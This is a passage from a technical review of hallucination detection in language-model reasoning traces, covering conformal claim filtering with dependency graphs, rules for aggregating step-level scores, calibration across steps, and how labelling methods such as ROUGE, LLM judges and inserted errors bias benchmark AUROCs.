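This closes the gap in the proof, but removing claim 2 now also removes claims 3 to 6, leaving only the opening supposition. To make such losses rarer, the researchers average a claim's own risk with the median risk of all the claims that follow from it. Claim 2 has a risk of 0.6 and the claims that follow from it have a median risk of 0.2, so its adjusted risk is 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the whole proof is kept. But averaging can also make a false premise look safer if the model repeats its consequences in most samples.

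The method guarantees that the filtered answer is coherently factual with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds even if the graphs are poor, because it requires only exchangeability. If a graph omits an arrow, some filtered held-out answers will have gaps, people will label them as incoherent, and the threshold will become stricter. The probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which shows that the method doesn't delete much more than it has to. This upper limit requires valid graphs and assumes that every unfiltered answer contains an error.

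The protection against poor graphs depends on how the claims are labelled. In the scheme that takes less work, annotators judge claims one at a time, assuming that each claim's premises in the graph are true. They therefore don't notice missing arrows, and the protection no longer holds. In the other scheme, annotators judge whole sets of claims without relying on the graph. On MATH, thresholds set with the claim-by-claim labels still met their targets when the researchers checked them against the whole-set labels. On FELM, a set of verbal reasoning problems with only claim-by-claim labels, the results sometimes missed their targets.

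At 90% coherent factuality on MATH, the filter kept close to 80% of the claims. Filtering without a graph missed the targets under the stricter definition. Answers filtered with the graph were also more useful for GPT to build on. GPT made errors on 28% of the problems when it started from scratch. When it completed answers filtered at the strictest setting, its error rate was 10% with the graph and 26% without it.

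A derivation without errors may still lack the final answer. At a 10% error target, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer, the same share as without a graph. In one example, the filter kept every step of a solution except the last, which gave the answer.

### Graphs drawn by a language model

A person could draw the arrows for six claims in a minute, but an automatic system has to get them from a language model. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave GPT-4o worked examples and asked it for a grid of ones and zeros showing which claims relied on which. They checked the first ten graphs by hand, and all ten met their definition, but turning one into an ideal graph took 1.8 edits on average. Ten is also a small sample. Even if a quarter of all such graphs were invalid, all ten would be valid about 6% of the time.

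Llama 3.1 70B did much worse. Only four of its first ten graphs were valid, and some of its graphs contained loops, in which a claim ends up supporting itself. The researchers replaced those graphs with simple chains in which each claim depends on the one before. The graphs they tried to make for biographies were nonsensical, as one might expect from text without a logical order.

Length is the main obstacle to applying this method to reasoning models. GPT-4o did poorly on answers with many claims. For a trace with 200 claims, the grid would have 40,000 entries, and one wrong arrow near the beginning could remove a large part of the argument. The later *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) also relies on a prompted language model for its graphs, so it doesn't avoid this problem.

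### Learning which claims to keep

Filtering claims by how often they recur across samples works badly for unusual but correct solutions. Hittesdorf and colleagues examined one solution whose twelve claims were all correct, but it used Vieta's formulas, which rarely appeared in the other samples. At a 6% error target, the filter deleted all twelve claims. More generally, it removed up to 60% of true claims at stricter targets.

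In April 2026, Hittesdorf and colleagues replaced the count with a learned score that combines up to 30 features, including the count itself, whether a claim is consistent with its premises, and the claim's position in the graph. An ordinary filter either keeps or deletes each claim, which gives training no gradual signal. They therefore used a smooth version of the filter, in which each claim has a probability of being kept, to train the score to keep as many true claims as possible. They used the original filter for new answers, so the guarantee still applies.

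The learned score kept nine of the twelve claims in the Vieta example. On 202 MATH problems with a 3% error target, it kept an average of 1.76 of 7.3 claims per problem, 141% more than the old score's 0.73, but slightly missed the target. At targets of 5% to 8%, it met the target and kept 60% to 105% more claims than the old score. At 2% or below, too few held-out answers contained errors to set a useful threshold, and the filter deleted every claim.

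The score relies heavily on structure. One claim in the Vieta example appeared in none of the other samples, and about 60% of its score came from its connections in the graph and its position in the solution. Hittesdorf and colleagues warn that the method may not generalise to reasoning that is well organised but wrong. Two annotators had verified the dependencies in the MATH graphs, so the results don't show how well the method works with unchecked ones.

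### Replacing a bad step

Filtering can only delete claims, but *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, July 2026) proposed checking each step of a scientific answer as the model writes it. If a step breaks a physical law or doesn't follow from earlier steps, the system keeps the steps that passed and has the model continue differently from there. It also builds a dependency graph as the answer grows and applies the same kind of conformal guarantee.

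Mo and colleagues report that their system reached 50.1% accuracy on PhyX, a set of physics problems with images, compared with 45.8% for GPT-4 and 49.8% for DeepSeek-R1. But the evidence is weak, because the paper gives two different accuracies for mechanics problems, 52.3% and 54.4%, and two for its own system on MATH. They also tested a version without the graph, which did better on PhyX than the full system, with 53.1% accuracy and a slightly higher share of scientifically valid steps.

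The system corrects the text from outside, but a model may also notice its own mistake and leave both the mistake and the correction in the trace. Filtering such a trace works only if the graph doesn't make the correction depend on the mistake it retracts. Otherwise, deleting the mistake also deletes the correction and the right answer that follows.

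## Combining step scores into one verdict

A user often needs a single decision about a trace, such as whether to accept the answer or check it. A detector that scores every step therefore needs an aggregation rule, which turns the step scores into one score for the whole trace. Let each step have a risk between 0 and 1, and let its confidence be 1 minus that risk. Five rules are common:

- Mean: average the risks of all the steps.
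- Maximum: take the highest risk of any step.
- Product: multiply the confidences of all the steps and subtract the result from 1.
- Last step: take the risk of the final step.
- Worst window: average the risk over every stretch of, say, ten consecutive steps and take the highest average.

### How length breaks each rule

Suppose a detector gives one faulty step a risk of 0.90 and the other steps in that trace 0.05, while every step of a sound trace gets 0.08. The faulty step is not the last one. The rules then give these scores:

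| Rule | 5 steps, one faulty | 5 steps, sound | 50 steps, one faulty | 50 steps, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.220 | 0.080 | 0.067 | 0.080 |
| Maximum | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.900 | 0.080 |
| Product | 0.919 | 0.341 | 0.992 | 0.985 |
| Last step | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| Worst window of ten | 0.220 | 0.080 | 0.135 | 0.080 |

The mean ranks the short traces correctly and the long ones wrongly, because 49 ordinary steps dilute the faulty one.

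The product ranks both pairs correctly, but it gives the sound 50-step trace a lower score than the faulty 5-step trace, so any threshold that catches the short faulty trace also flags the long sound one. Even a confidence of 0.99 per step gives a product of only 0.37 over 100 steps and 0.13 over 200. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) notes that this length bias is well established in work on scoring sequences. The usual repair is the geometric mean, which takes the nth root of a product of n confidences. This removes the automatic decline but brings back some dilution. The geometric mean still ranks the two 50-step traces correctly, with 0.908 for the faulty one and 0.920 for the sound one, but at 100 steps the faulty trace would get 0.929 and score higher than the sound one.

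Rejecting the long, sound trace because of its product would be justified if 0.08 were each step's true probability of error, since 50 such steps would contain four errors on average. But many detectors' scores only rank steps, and multiplying those scores has no clear meaning.

*End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering* (Dang, Le and Nguyen, 2026) still multiplies the confidences of the steps. It used a language model to judge a chatbot's answers in up to three, five or seven steps, depending on the setting, and sent any verdict whose product fell below a fixed threshold to a person. At 0.95 per step, three steps give 0.86 and seven give 0.70, so a threshold of 0.8 would accept the three-step verdict but send the seven-step one to a person.

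The maximum looks best in the table only because the sound traces contain no false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, and the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in n sound steps is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. A rule that rejects a trace on any alarm would then reject 9.6% of sound 5-step traces, 63.6% of sound 50-step traces and 98.2% of sound 200-step traces. To keep the rate at 9.6% for 50 steps, the detector could wrongly flag only 0.2% of sound steps, and the stricter threshold this requires would miss more real errors. In practice false alarms probably cluster, for instance because a detector wrongly flags many steps in a trace written in a certain style, so fewer sound traces would contain one.

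The last-step rule uses only the final score, so the number of steps doesn't in itself distort the verdict. But the rule ignores four scores in a five-step trace and 199 in a 200-step trace, which makes sense only if the last score reflects everything before it. The worst-window rule averages the scores within each window of steps and takes the highest average. Averaging dampens single false alarms, but it also dilutes single errors, and a longer trace has more windows in which a high average can occur by chance.

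### What a late correction does

In the pencil trace, the model writes 36 × 2 = 62 in step 3, builds on it in steps 4 and 5, and corrects it in step 6. Suppose a detector gives step 3 a risk of 0.9, steps 4 and 5 a risk of 0.6, and the other five steps 0.05. The maximum reaches 0.9 at step 3 and stays there, because later steps can raise a maximum but never lower it. The correction can't undo step 3's effect on the product either. Flagging the trace is right if the target is any false claim, but it is a false alarm if the target is a wrong final answer or an error the model never corrects.

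The mean falls from 0.44 after step 5 to 0.29 after step 8, but it would have fallen just as far if the model had kept the wrong total and filled the last three steps with harmless remarks. The last-step rule gives 0.05, which is correct here, though a confident "so the answer is 272" might have received the same score.

### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated trace

Better step scores would not fully fix the product, which can be wrong even when each score is perfectly calibrated. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show this in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* with two steps whose correctness depends on one fair coin toss. In the first version, both steps are right on heads and wrong on tails. Each is right half the time, so a constant confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. The product is 0.25, but the chance that both steps are right is 0.5. In the second version, the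 first step is right only on heads and the second only on tails. A confidence of 0.5 is still calibrated for each step and the product is still 0.25, but the two steps are never both right.

For two steps with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the exact chance that both are right is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. The plain product is correct only when ρ is zero. For longer traces, multiplication is exact if each factor is the chance that a step is right given that all the earlier steps were right.

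That condition matters when later steps inherit errors. Suppose one 10-step trace in ten goes wrong at step 1 and every later step inherits the error, while the other nine traces are flawless. Each step is then right 90% of the time, so the product is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The true share of flawless traces is 0.9, and the product is lower because it counts the same mistake at all ten steps.

Lin and colleagues split the total error of the product into two parts:

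∏c − R = (∏c − ∏p) − (R − ∏p).

c is a step's stated confidence, p is its actual accuracy, and R is the chance that every step is right. The first bracket is positive when the model is overconfident, and the second is positive when errors cluster in the same traces. Because the second is subtracted, overconfidence and clustering can partly offset each other.

To measure the two parts, the researchers had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions from GSM8K or TriviaQA, either in one shared context or separately, with 150 chains per condition. Only GSM8K questions in a shared context showed a positive correlation between errors, and its margin of error barely excluded zero. In that condition, multiplying overconfident scores overstated the chance of a flawless chain by 0.47 (the first bracket), and the clustering of errors reduced the overstatement by 0.05 (the second), to about 0.42.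 A model that states 0.97 confidence and is right 80% of the time is off by 0.17 on one step, but over four steps the product is 0.89 and the true figure is 0.41. Across the four conditions, the calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single steps and 0.36 to 0.53 for chains. A learned rule that ignored dependence removed most of the error.

These formulas assume that one wrong step ruins the trace for good. The pencil trace violates that assumption because three of its steps are false but its answer is right. Lin and colleagues discuss an alternative label that counts a step as successful if the model could still reach the goal after it. The product of these labels then equals the outcome by definition. But nobody can observe such a label while the model is writing, and estimating it is as hard as predicting the outcome.

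### Measurements on runs of up to 50 steps

Errors have little chance to spread between unrelated questions, so Lin and colleagues also tested agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agents act and receive observations, and a failed action uses up some of their limited steps. Their traces therefore differ from pure reasoning, which gets no feedback from an environment after a mistake.

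Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes across 134 games, with a limit of 50 steps per episode. A planner built into the simulation measured the distance to the goal, and a step counted as right if it didn't increase that distance. Multiplying the average accuracies of the first 20 steps gave 0.490, but the actual chance of getting all 20 right was 0.622. At 50 steps, the product was 0.139, about half the actual chance of 0.274. These products use measured accuracy instead of stated confidence, so the whole gap comes from dependence between steps.

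The agent's own confidence in single steps was too low at all 50 positions. Its forecast of its chance of finishing the task was on average 0.12 too low over the first ten steps and 0.42 too high over the last ten. Part of this shift occurred because successful episodes tended to finish early, which left a larger share of failures at later steps, so even a constant forecast would have drifted towards overconfidence.

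A rule that used only the number of steps taken so far predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.755. The product of the agent's confidences reached 0.732, and its direct forecast of success reached 0.533. For Llama 3.1 8B, the three figures were 0.768, 0.662 and 0.293. The last is below 0.5, which means the forecast tended to be higher in episodes that failed. Recalibrating that forecast brought its calibration error below 0.001, but only by making it nearly constant.

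Some errors go undetected under any rule for combining step scores. Qwen's stated confidence in its action still averaged 0.86 at the first wrong step of an episode, so even the lowest confidence in the episode might come from a harmless step.

### When the rule matters more than the signal

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, used four rules to combine the same step confidences into one score, to predict whether a model completed its task. Five models stated a confidence with every action, under three prompting methods. Each method ran on 100 tasks per benchmark. The table gives AUROCs for GPT-5.1 with the simplest prompt on WebShop (online shopping), ALFWorld and REAL (copies of real websites). The last two rows use no confidences.

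| Score for the run | WebShop | ALFWorld | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.424 |
| Mean | 0.783 | 0.645 | 0.526 |
| Minimum confidence | 0.775 | 0.712 | 0.564 |
| Product | 0.781 | 0.909 | 0.503 |
| Product of random numbers | 0.712 | 0.916 | 0.540 |
| 1 divided by the number of steps | 0.735 | 0.957 | 0.529 |

On ALFWorld, changing the rule for combining step scores moved the AUROC from 0.645 to 0.909, while changing the prompting method under a fixed rule moved it by at most 0.13. No rule was best on all three benchmarks, so a researcher who tries several and reports only the best result can make almost any method look good.

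The 0.909 is also misleading. Failed ALFWorld runs were longer than successful ones, and a product of confidences shrinks with every step, so the product detects length. Multiplying random numbers instead of the agent's confidences worked slightly better, and the step count alone worked better still. The effect was weaker on WebShop and nearly absent on REAL.

Matsnev's formula defines the product as a geometric mean, but the published figures fit a plain product. The geometric mean of random numbers between 0 and 1 averages about 0.4 over 5 steps and 0.37 over 50, so it barely differs between short and long runs. The random scores on ALFWorld also had a calibration error of 0.565 when the agent succeeded 57.5% of the time, which implies that nearly all the scores were close to zero. The result is therefore good evidence against the plain product but little evidence either way about the geometric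 mean.

### What the step scores predict

Another reason no rule works best everywhere is that step scores can mean different things. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes scores for whether a step is correct from scores trained on rollouts, which estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. Multiplying the scores or taking their minimum is reasonable for the first kind, but each rollout score already accounts for the earlier steps. If the chance of success stays at 0.7 through ten steps, the last score is 0.7, but the product is about 0.03.

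The paper tested this by having verifiers pick the best of eight solutions to a problem. For several verifiers trained on rollouts, the last score worked significantly better than the product or the minimum. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) had also found that the last score did poorly for verifiers trained on human step labels and much better for those trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. *SPARE* (2025), which labels steps by comparing them with a reference solution, also got its best results from the last score, while the minimum and the product sometimes did worse than an outcome verifier.

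Other comparisons found smaller differences or different winners:

- In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the last score and the product differed by at most one percentage point in average accuracy for Qwen2.5 1.5B and two Llama models.
- *Grounding the Score* (2026) compared five rules on problems with images, and the geometric mean was best or nearly best.
- *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found the mean slightly ahead of the minimum but adopted the minimum anyway, on the principle that one error invalidates a proof.

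Length bias in these rules is less of a problem when picking the best of several solutions than in detection. The candidates all answer the same problem and may be similar in length, so the bias would affect them about equally. A detector, however, has to compare a 10-step trace on one question with a 200-step trace on another.

### Confidence in the weakest stretch

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, which first appeared in 2025, apply the worst-window idea to token probabilities. At each position, they take the model's n most likely tokens and compute

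C = −(1/n) Σ log P(token).

C is high when the model is sure, because the other candidates then have tiny probabilities. With n = 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give C = 2.31, while 0.5 and 0.4 give C = 0.80.

*Deep Think with Confidence* argues that averaging token confidence, C, over the whole trace can hide a sharp local drop, such as one around a run of phrases like "wait" and "think again", and that errors tend to follow such drops. Its method instead averages C over groups of tokens, then scores the trace by its least confident group, the least confident 10% of groups, or its final portion. It uses these scores to discard low-scoring traces before a vote or to give high-scoring ones more weight.

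That means the worst window detects hesitation, which isn't the same as error. In the pencil trace, "Wait" begins the correction, and the model may have written the incorrect product before it with full confidence.

The worst window's score also depends on window size. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) reports that the original work used windows of 2,048 tokens, but itself used 64 for problems that needed less reasoning. Qwen3-8B's traces on TruthfulQA averaged 2,294 tokens, with about 35 per step, so one 2,048-token window would cover most of an average trace, and the worst window would score close to the mean. DeepSeek-R1's responses of about 15,500 tokens would fill seven or eight windows, but a single bad step of 35 tokens would still make up less than 2% of its window.

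*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) confirms that the score based on the least confident 10% of groups depends strongly on how the trace is divided into groups. Even at its best group length, this score was worse at separating right traces from wrong ones than NeuralConf, another score in the paper, when NeuralConf was given a long final segment of the trace.

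Scoring a trace by its weakest part doesn't always change the outcome. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) selects a model's most confident traces by scoring each one on its least likely 10% of tokens. Averaging over the full trace instead gave almost the same rankings (correlation 0.983).

### A running score that can fall

*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* trains one probe for each of its two labels. The step probe detects new errors, and the second probe detects whether the reasoning has gone wrong. The second probe takes the step probe's score as an extra input and replaces the fixed rule for combining step scores. Its score at the end of the trace is the verdict. Unlike a maximum, this score can fall after a correction.

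The researchers combined the hidden states of individual tokens by averaging only within the current step, giving its last token about 2.7 times the weight of its first. Averaging all the tokens so far would dilute new information, since step 200 would contribute about half a percent of the total. Their method raised the step probe's AUROC by 3 to 6 points, depending on the model.

Claude 4.5 labelled the traces, which averaged 18 to 32 steps. The table shows how well the final running score detected a wrong outcome, compared with a probe that was trained on the same labels and averages all the tokens so far.

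| Model | Running score | Average of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.727 | 0.611 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.811 | 0.787 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.922 | 0.913 |

The gain is large for Llama but within the reported variation for the distilled DeepSeek model, the only reasoning model of the three. For Llama, the running score classified 78% of traces correctly, but 73% of Llama's answers were wrong, so marking every trace as wrong would have done nearly as well. The main comparison also leaves out the simplest alternatives, the maximum and the mean of the step scores, so it doesn't show that a second probe is necessary.

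The running score rose quickly after an error and fell only after several sound steps in a row. The researchers present this as a property of hallucination, but their training method may contribute to it. One part of the training penalty applies only when the step score is higher than the running score:

penalty = max(0, step − running)² × step².

A step score of 0.9 with a running score of 0.3 incurs a penalty of 0.29, while a step score of 0.3 with a running score of 0.9 incurs none. This term pushes the running score up after an alarm and never pushes it down. Whatever the cause, a running score that falls slowly is a problem when a correction comes late. The pencil trace ends two steps after its correction, which may be too soon for the running score to fall.

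### Matching the rule to the target

The choice depends on what the detector should find and on what its step scores estimate.

| Target | What each step score should estimate | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | the chance of ending with the right answer | last step |
| Any false claim or invalid inference | the risk that this step is wrong | maximum, with a threshold for each length |
| Error the model never corrects | whether the reasoning so far rests on an error | last value of a running score |
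| Chance that every step is right | the chance that this step is right if all earlier ones are | product |
| Average share of faulty steps | a calibrated risk that this step is wrong | mean |

Scoring a trace by its worst window suits a looser target, a long stretch of low confidence, and is most useful for deciding which traces to leave out of a vote. None of the rules can separate new errors from those inherited from earlier steps, because that requires links between steps, such as the premise graphs of Mukherjee and colleagues.

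A researcher can use sound traces to set a separate threshold for each range of lengths. For traces of 40 to 60 steps, they would collect sound traces in that range, record the highest step risk in each, and choose the threshold that only 10% of them exceed. This method accounts for false alarms that cluster in the same trace, while the formula 1 − 0.98ⁿ assumes that false alarms are independent. Whichever rule they use to combine step scores, the researcher should also test a score based only on the number of steps. On ALFWorld, that score beat every rule that used GPT-5.1's confidences under the simplest prompt.

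## How benchmarks and their labels distort the comparison

An AUROC is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it. If the labels inflate a detector's AUROC on short answers or lower it on long traces, its accuracy will seem to collapse when a model reasons, even if the detector works as well as before.

In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that only 9% used human labels. About 39% used a language model as the judge, and 28% measured word overlap with a reference answer. Of the 61 papers with automatic labels, only 14 checked them against human judgements.

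### How ROUGE marks down longer answers

ROUGE is a family of overlap measures that researchers first used to assess summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, allowing gaps. Recall, R, is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the reference, and precision, P, is the length of the sequence divided by the length of the answer. The usual score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), and an answer counts as correct if its score passes a threshold such as 0.3.

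*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives the example of a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. It correctly answered 1813 in a twelve-word sentence, but the reference answer was just "1813". Recall is 1 but precision is 1/12, so F1 is 0.15 and the answer counts as a hallucination. When the reference is one word, an answer of n words can score at most 2/(n + 1), so every answer of more than five words fails. However, the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes.

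### When the detector and the label both depend on length

Labelling mistakes do limited harm if they have nothing to do with the detector's scores. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derived a formula for this case, which simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(a + b − 1).

Here a is the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b is the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. If both are 0.9, detectors with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 will have measured AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.66. The label errors lower both scores but don't change which detector ranks higher.

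That no longer holds if something like length affects both the detector's scores and the labelling mistakes. Suppose a model gives four one-word answers and four twelve-word answers, with two right and two wrong in each group. ROUGE labels all the long answers as wrong, which leaves only two answers labelled right. Three detectors would then score as follows:

| Detector | AUROC with true labels | AUROC with ROUGE labels |
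|---|---|---|
| Flags every wrong answer and nothing else | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Treats longer answers as more suspicious | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Treats shorter answers as more suspicious | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Counting words is useless here, but ROUGE makes it look as good as a perfect detector.

Santilli and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They tested eight uncertainty methods on four models and four question sets, and labelled the answers in seven ways. Changing only the labels changed the ranking of the uncertainty methods. Scores based only on length were competitive when the labels came from word overlap or from embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), but they came last when language models did the labelling. Four people also rated each of 450 answers, and of the labelling methods, the language-model judges agreed with them best.

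*The Illusion of Progress* measured how far published detectors' scores fall when the labels improve. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer questions from NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA, and labelled the answers with both ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three question sets, first with the ROUGE-L labels and then with the GPT-4o-mini labels.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
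|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 → 0.760 | 0.782 → 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 → 0.686 | 0.817 → 0.656 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 → 0.725 | 0.737 → 0.570 |
| Effective rank (spread of activations) | 0.765 → 0.638 | 0.765 → 0.611 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 → 0.643 | 0.908 → 0.644 |

With ROUGE labels, length alone beat every published detector on both models. With the better labels, semantic entropy and EigenScore beat it on both.

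Perplexity had the largest fall of any published detector, from 0.852 to 0.584 with Mistral on NQ-Open. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that figure divides by the lower score, and the drop relative to the original score is 31.5%. ROUGE accepted only 7.8% of Mistral's answers to those questions, while GPT-4o-mini accepted 39.0%, so ROUGE rejected at least four in five of the answers that GPT-4o-mini accepted.

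Three people also labelled 200 of these answers. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, was 0.72 between their labels and the judge's, and 0.14 between theirs and ROUGE's. The researchers deliberately chose many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE would probably do better on a random sample. ROUGE labels also distort the results less when answers are short. When Llama was first given five examples of the expected format, perplexity's average score as a detector was 0.783 with ROUGE labels and 0.784 with the judge's.

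Inflated scores on short answers make any drop on long traces look larger. This concern applies to the early tests of semantic entropy by Kuhn and colleagues, who labelled answers by word overlap. It doesn't apply to the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported, because GPT-4 labelled those answers.

### Length as a real signal in traces

Maths problems mostly avoid ROUGE's bias because a program can check the final answer regardless of the trace's length. But wrong traces do tend to be longer. *U-Space* (2026) found that their median length was 1.33 to 4.79 times that of correct traces, depending on the benchmark, although the two groups' lengths overlapped a great deal.

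In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, length alone had an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 on MATH-500, and it worked about as well for models with reasoning training as for those without it. On other benchmarks the AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220. A detector that mostly measures length could therefore do well on one benchmark and badly on another, and the drop is easy to mistake for a failure to handle reasoning.

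Readers can check whether a paper includes a length-only baseline or separate results for outputs of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs for four length bands, and its detector beat a language-model judge in all of them. For the longest tenth of outputs, the detector scored 0.865 and the judge 0.803, but with only 31 examples the margins of error overlapped. Even the longest output was under 900 characters, far shorter than a typical reasoning trace.

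Labels can also come to depend on length again if researchers limit how many tokens a model may write. A trace that reaches the limit has no final answer, so an automatic check will probably mark it wrong, and any detector that responds to length will benefit.

### Labelling a trace by its final answer

Many studies label a whole trace by its final answer. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), for example, tests whether changes in uncertainty over a trace predict a correct answer. This test suits systems that accept or reject answers, but it underrates detectors that find faulty steps.

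When labels depend only on the final answer, even a perfect detector of faulty steps would be penalized for flagging right answers reached through a mistake. At the rates of such mistakes that Zheng and colleagues found in ProcessBench, the detector's AUROC would fall from 0.98 on GSM8K, the easiest set, to 0.91 on MATH, 0.84 on OlympiadBench and 0.74 on Omni-MATH, the hardest.

The same labels favour a detector that looks only at the final answer. If the labels come only from an answer key, nobody checked the steps, so the results can't show whether a detector finds bad reasoning.

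### Language models as judges

A good judge removes most of ROUGE's length bias but still makes mistakes. Ilia and Aziz compared seven detectors under human and automatic labels, and found that labelling mistakes tended to lower the best detectors' scores most. On TriviaQA answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.92 with human labels, which fell by 0.11 on average with automatic labels that matched the human ones fairly well. The worst detector's AUROC was 0.69 with human labels and fell by 0.07. Random mistakes would produce some of this pattern, because they shrink every score's distance from 0.5 by the same fraction, so higher scores fall further.

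Traces are harder to judge than short answers. In *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), judges had to pick the correct response from each of 350 pairs on difficult questions, and GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. Judges have improved greatly since then, but even GPT-5 mislabelled steps on Hard2Verify. Noisier labels can make a detector look worse on traces even if it works equally well on both kinds of output. If its true AUROC is 0.90 on both, its measured AUROC will be 0.88 with labels that are 97% reliable and 0.78 with labels that are 85% reliable.

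The bias instead favors the detector if it and the judge make the same mistakes. Santilli and colleagues warn that using one language model for both jobs could inflate the detector's score, since an error that both overlook counts as a correct pass. It therefore helps to know which model produced the labels and whether people verified a sample from traces of similar length, because a judge that agrees with people on trivia answers may still mislabel step 150 of a proof.

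Researchers also have a lot of freedom in how they label answers. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) showed that picking a convenient labelling method can move a favoured detector up the rankings. A detector's lead is more convincing if it holds under two different labelling methods.

### Inserted errors and natural ones

Natural errors are rare and expensive to label, so *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) inserts errors at known locations in correct text. *PRMBench* (2025) does the same for reasoning, with human checks on 6,216 solutions that average 13.4 steps.

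Errors that researchers insert can be easier to find than errors that models make themselves. Suppose researchers change 36 × 2 = 72 to 62 in a correct solution to the pencil problem but leave the total at 432. The next line contradicts the error, whereas a model that made the mistake itself would probably have written 422. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of false-citation detection, GPT-5.1 scored 0.85 on citations that researchers had altered and 0.66 on ones that language models had written.

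Inserted errors may also differ in kind from the errors models make themselves. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) examined 74 incorrect solutions by GPT-4 and found that only 7 contained the kind of calculation error its experiments had inserted. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models on inserted errors, and the models learned to correct those errors reliably but not their own.

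In *HalluPeer* (2026), however, a detector trained only on inserted errors found all 20 natural errors in a set of 1,161 real peer reviews. But the sample is small, and a detector that catches only 86% of natural errors on average would still have a 5% chance of finding all 20.

Inserted errors usually inflate a detector's score, so they understate the gap if only the trace benchmark uses them and overstate it if only the short-answer benchmark does. Pre-written answers cause a similar problem in short-answer benchmarks. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six datasets. In four of them, the prompt contained a correct answer and a hallucinated one, and some detectors scored between 0.85 and 1.00. Results were much worse on the other two, where models had written the answers freely. On HaluBench, supervised probes reached 0.91, but methods trained without labels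 stayed near chance. On RAGTruth, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

The datasets also differ in subject and difficulty, so the pre-written answers may not explain the whole difference. The text-only baseline, which scored 0.98 on HaluEval, compares answers with the reference, which no detector in use could do. But if a detector already performed close to chance on ordinary text, reasoning can't be the reason it fails on traces. Words such as "inject", "perturb" and "corrupt" in a dataset's description are a reason to look for separate results on the model's own errors.

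### How well annotators agree

People agree fairly well about short answers. Ilia and Aziz report a kappa of 0.88 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on ambiguous questions, and *The Illusion of Progress* reports 0.80.

Reasoning steps are harder to label than short answers. In ProcessBench, annotators with doctoral-level expertise looked for the first wrong step and had reference solutions to help them. The table shows how often the first three annotators all agreed.

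| Problem set | Sound solutions | Flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.9% | 66.7% |
| MATH | 91.9% | 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 85.0% | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 80.1% | 47.8% |

These figures exclude the disputed solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded, so the original agreement was lower. They aren't comparable with kappa, which corrects for chance and here measures agreement on a simpler choice between right and wrong. Discarding the disputed solutions makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes cases that detectors would probably find difficult, so the scores may overstate how well detectors work on ordinary traces.

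Annotators can also agree that a text contains an error but disagree about where it begins and ends. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) compared each annotator's markings on 154 examples with the majority view of the others. The average F1 was 0.65 when they counted overlapping characters, but 0.29 when they required identical boundaries. A detector that scores 0.29 on exact boundaries might therefore be doing as well as a person, but readers can tell only if the study reports a human score on the same measure.

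### Which questions and whose traces

The share of wrong answers in a test set doesn't in itself change AUROC, but it strongly affects precision, the share of flags that are correct. The detector in *HalluPeer* wrongly flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews, or about 252, and because few reviews contained errors, only about 7% of its flags were correct. If half the reviews had contained errors, its precision would have been 82%. ProcessBench, which has equal numbers of right and wrong final answers before annotation, would likewise overstate the precision of a verifier used where most solutions are sound. Readers should compare the error rate in the test with the one they expect in use.

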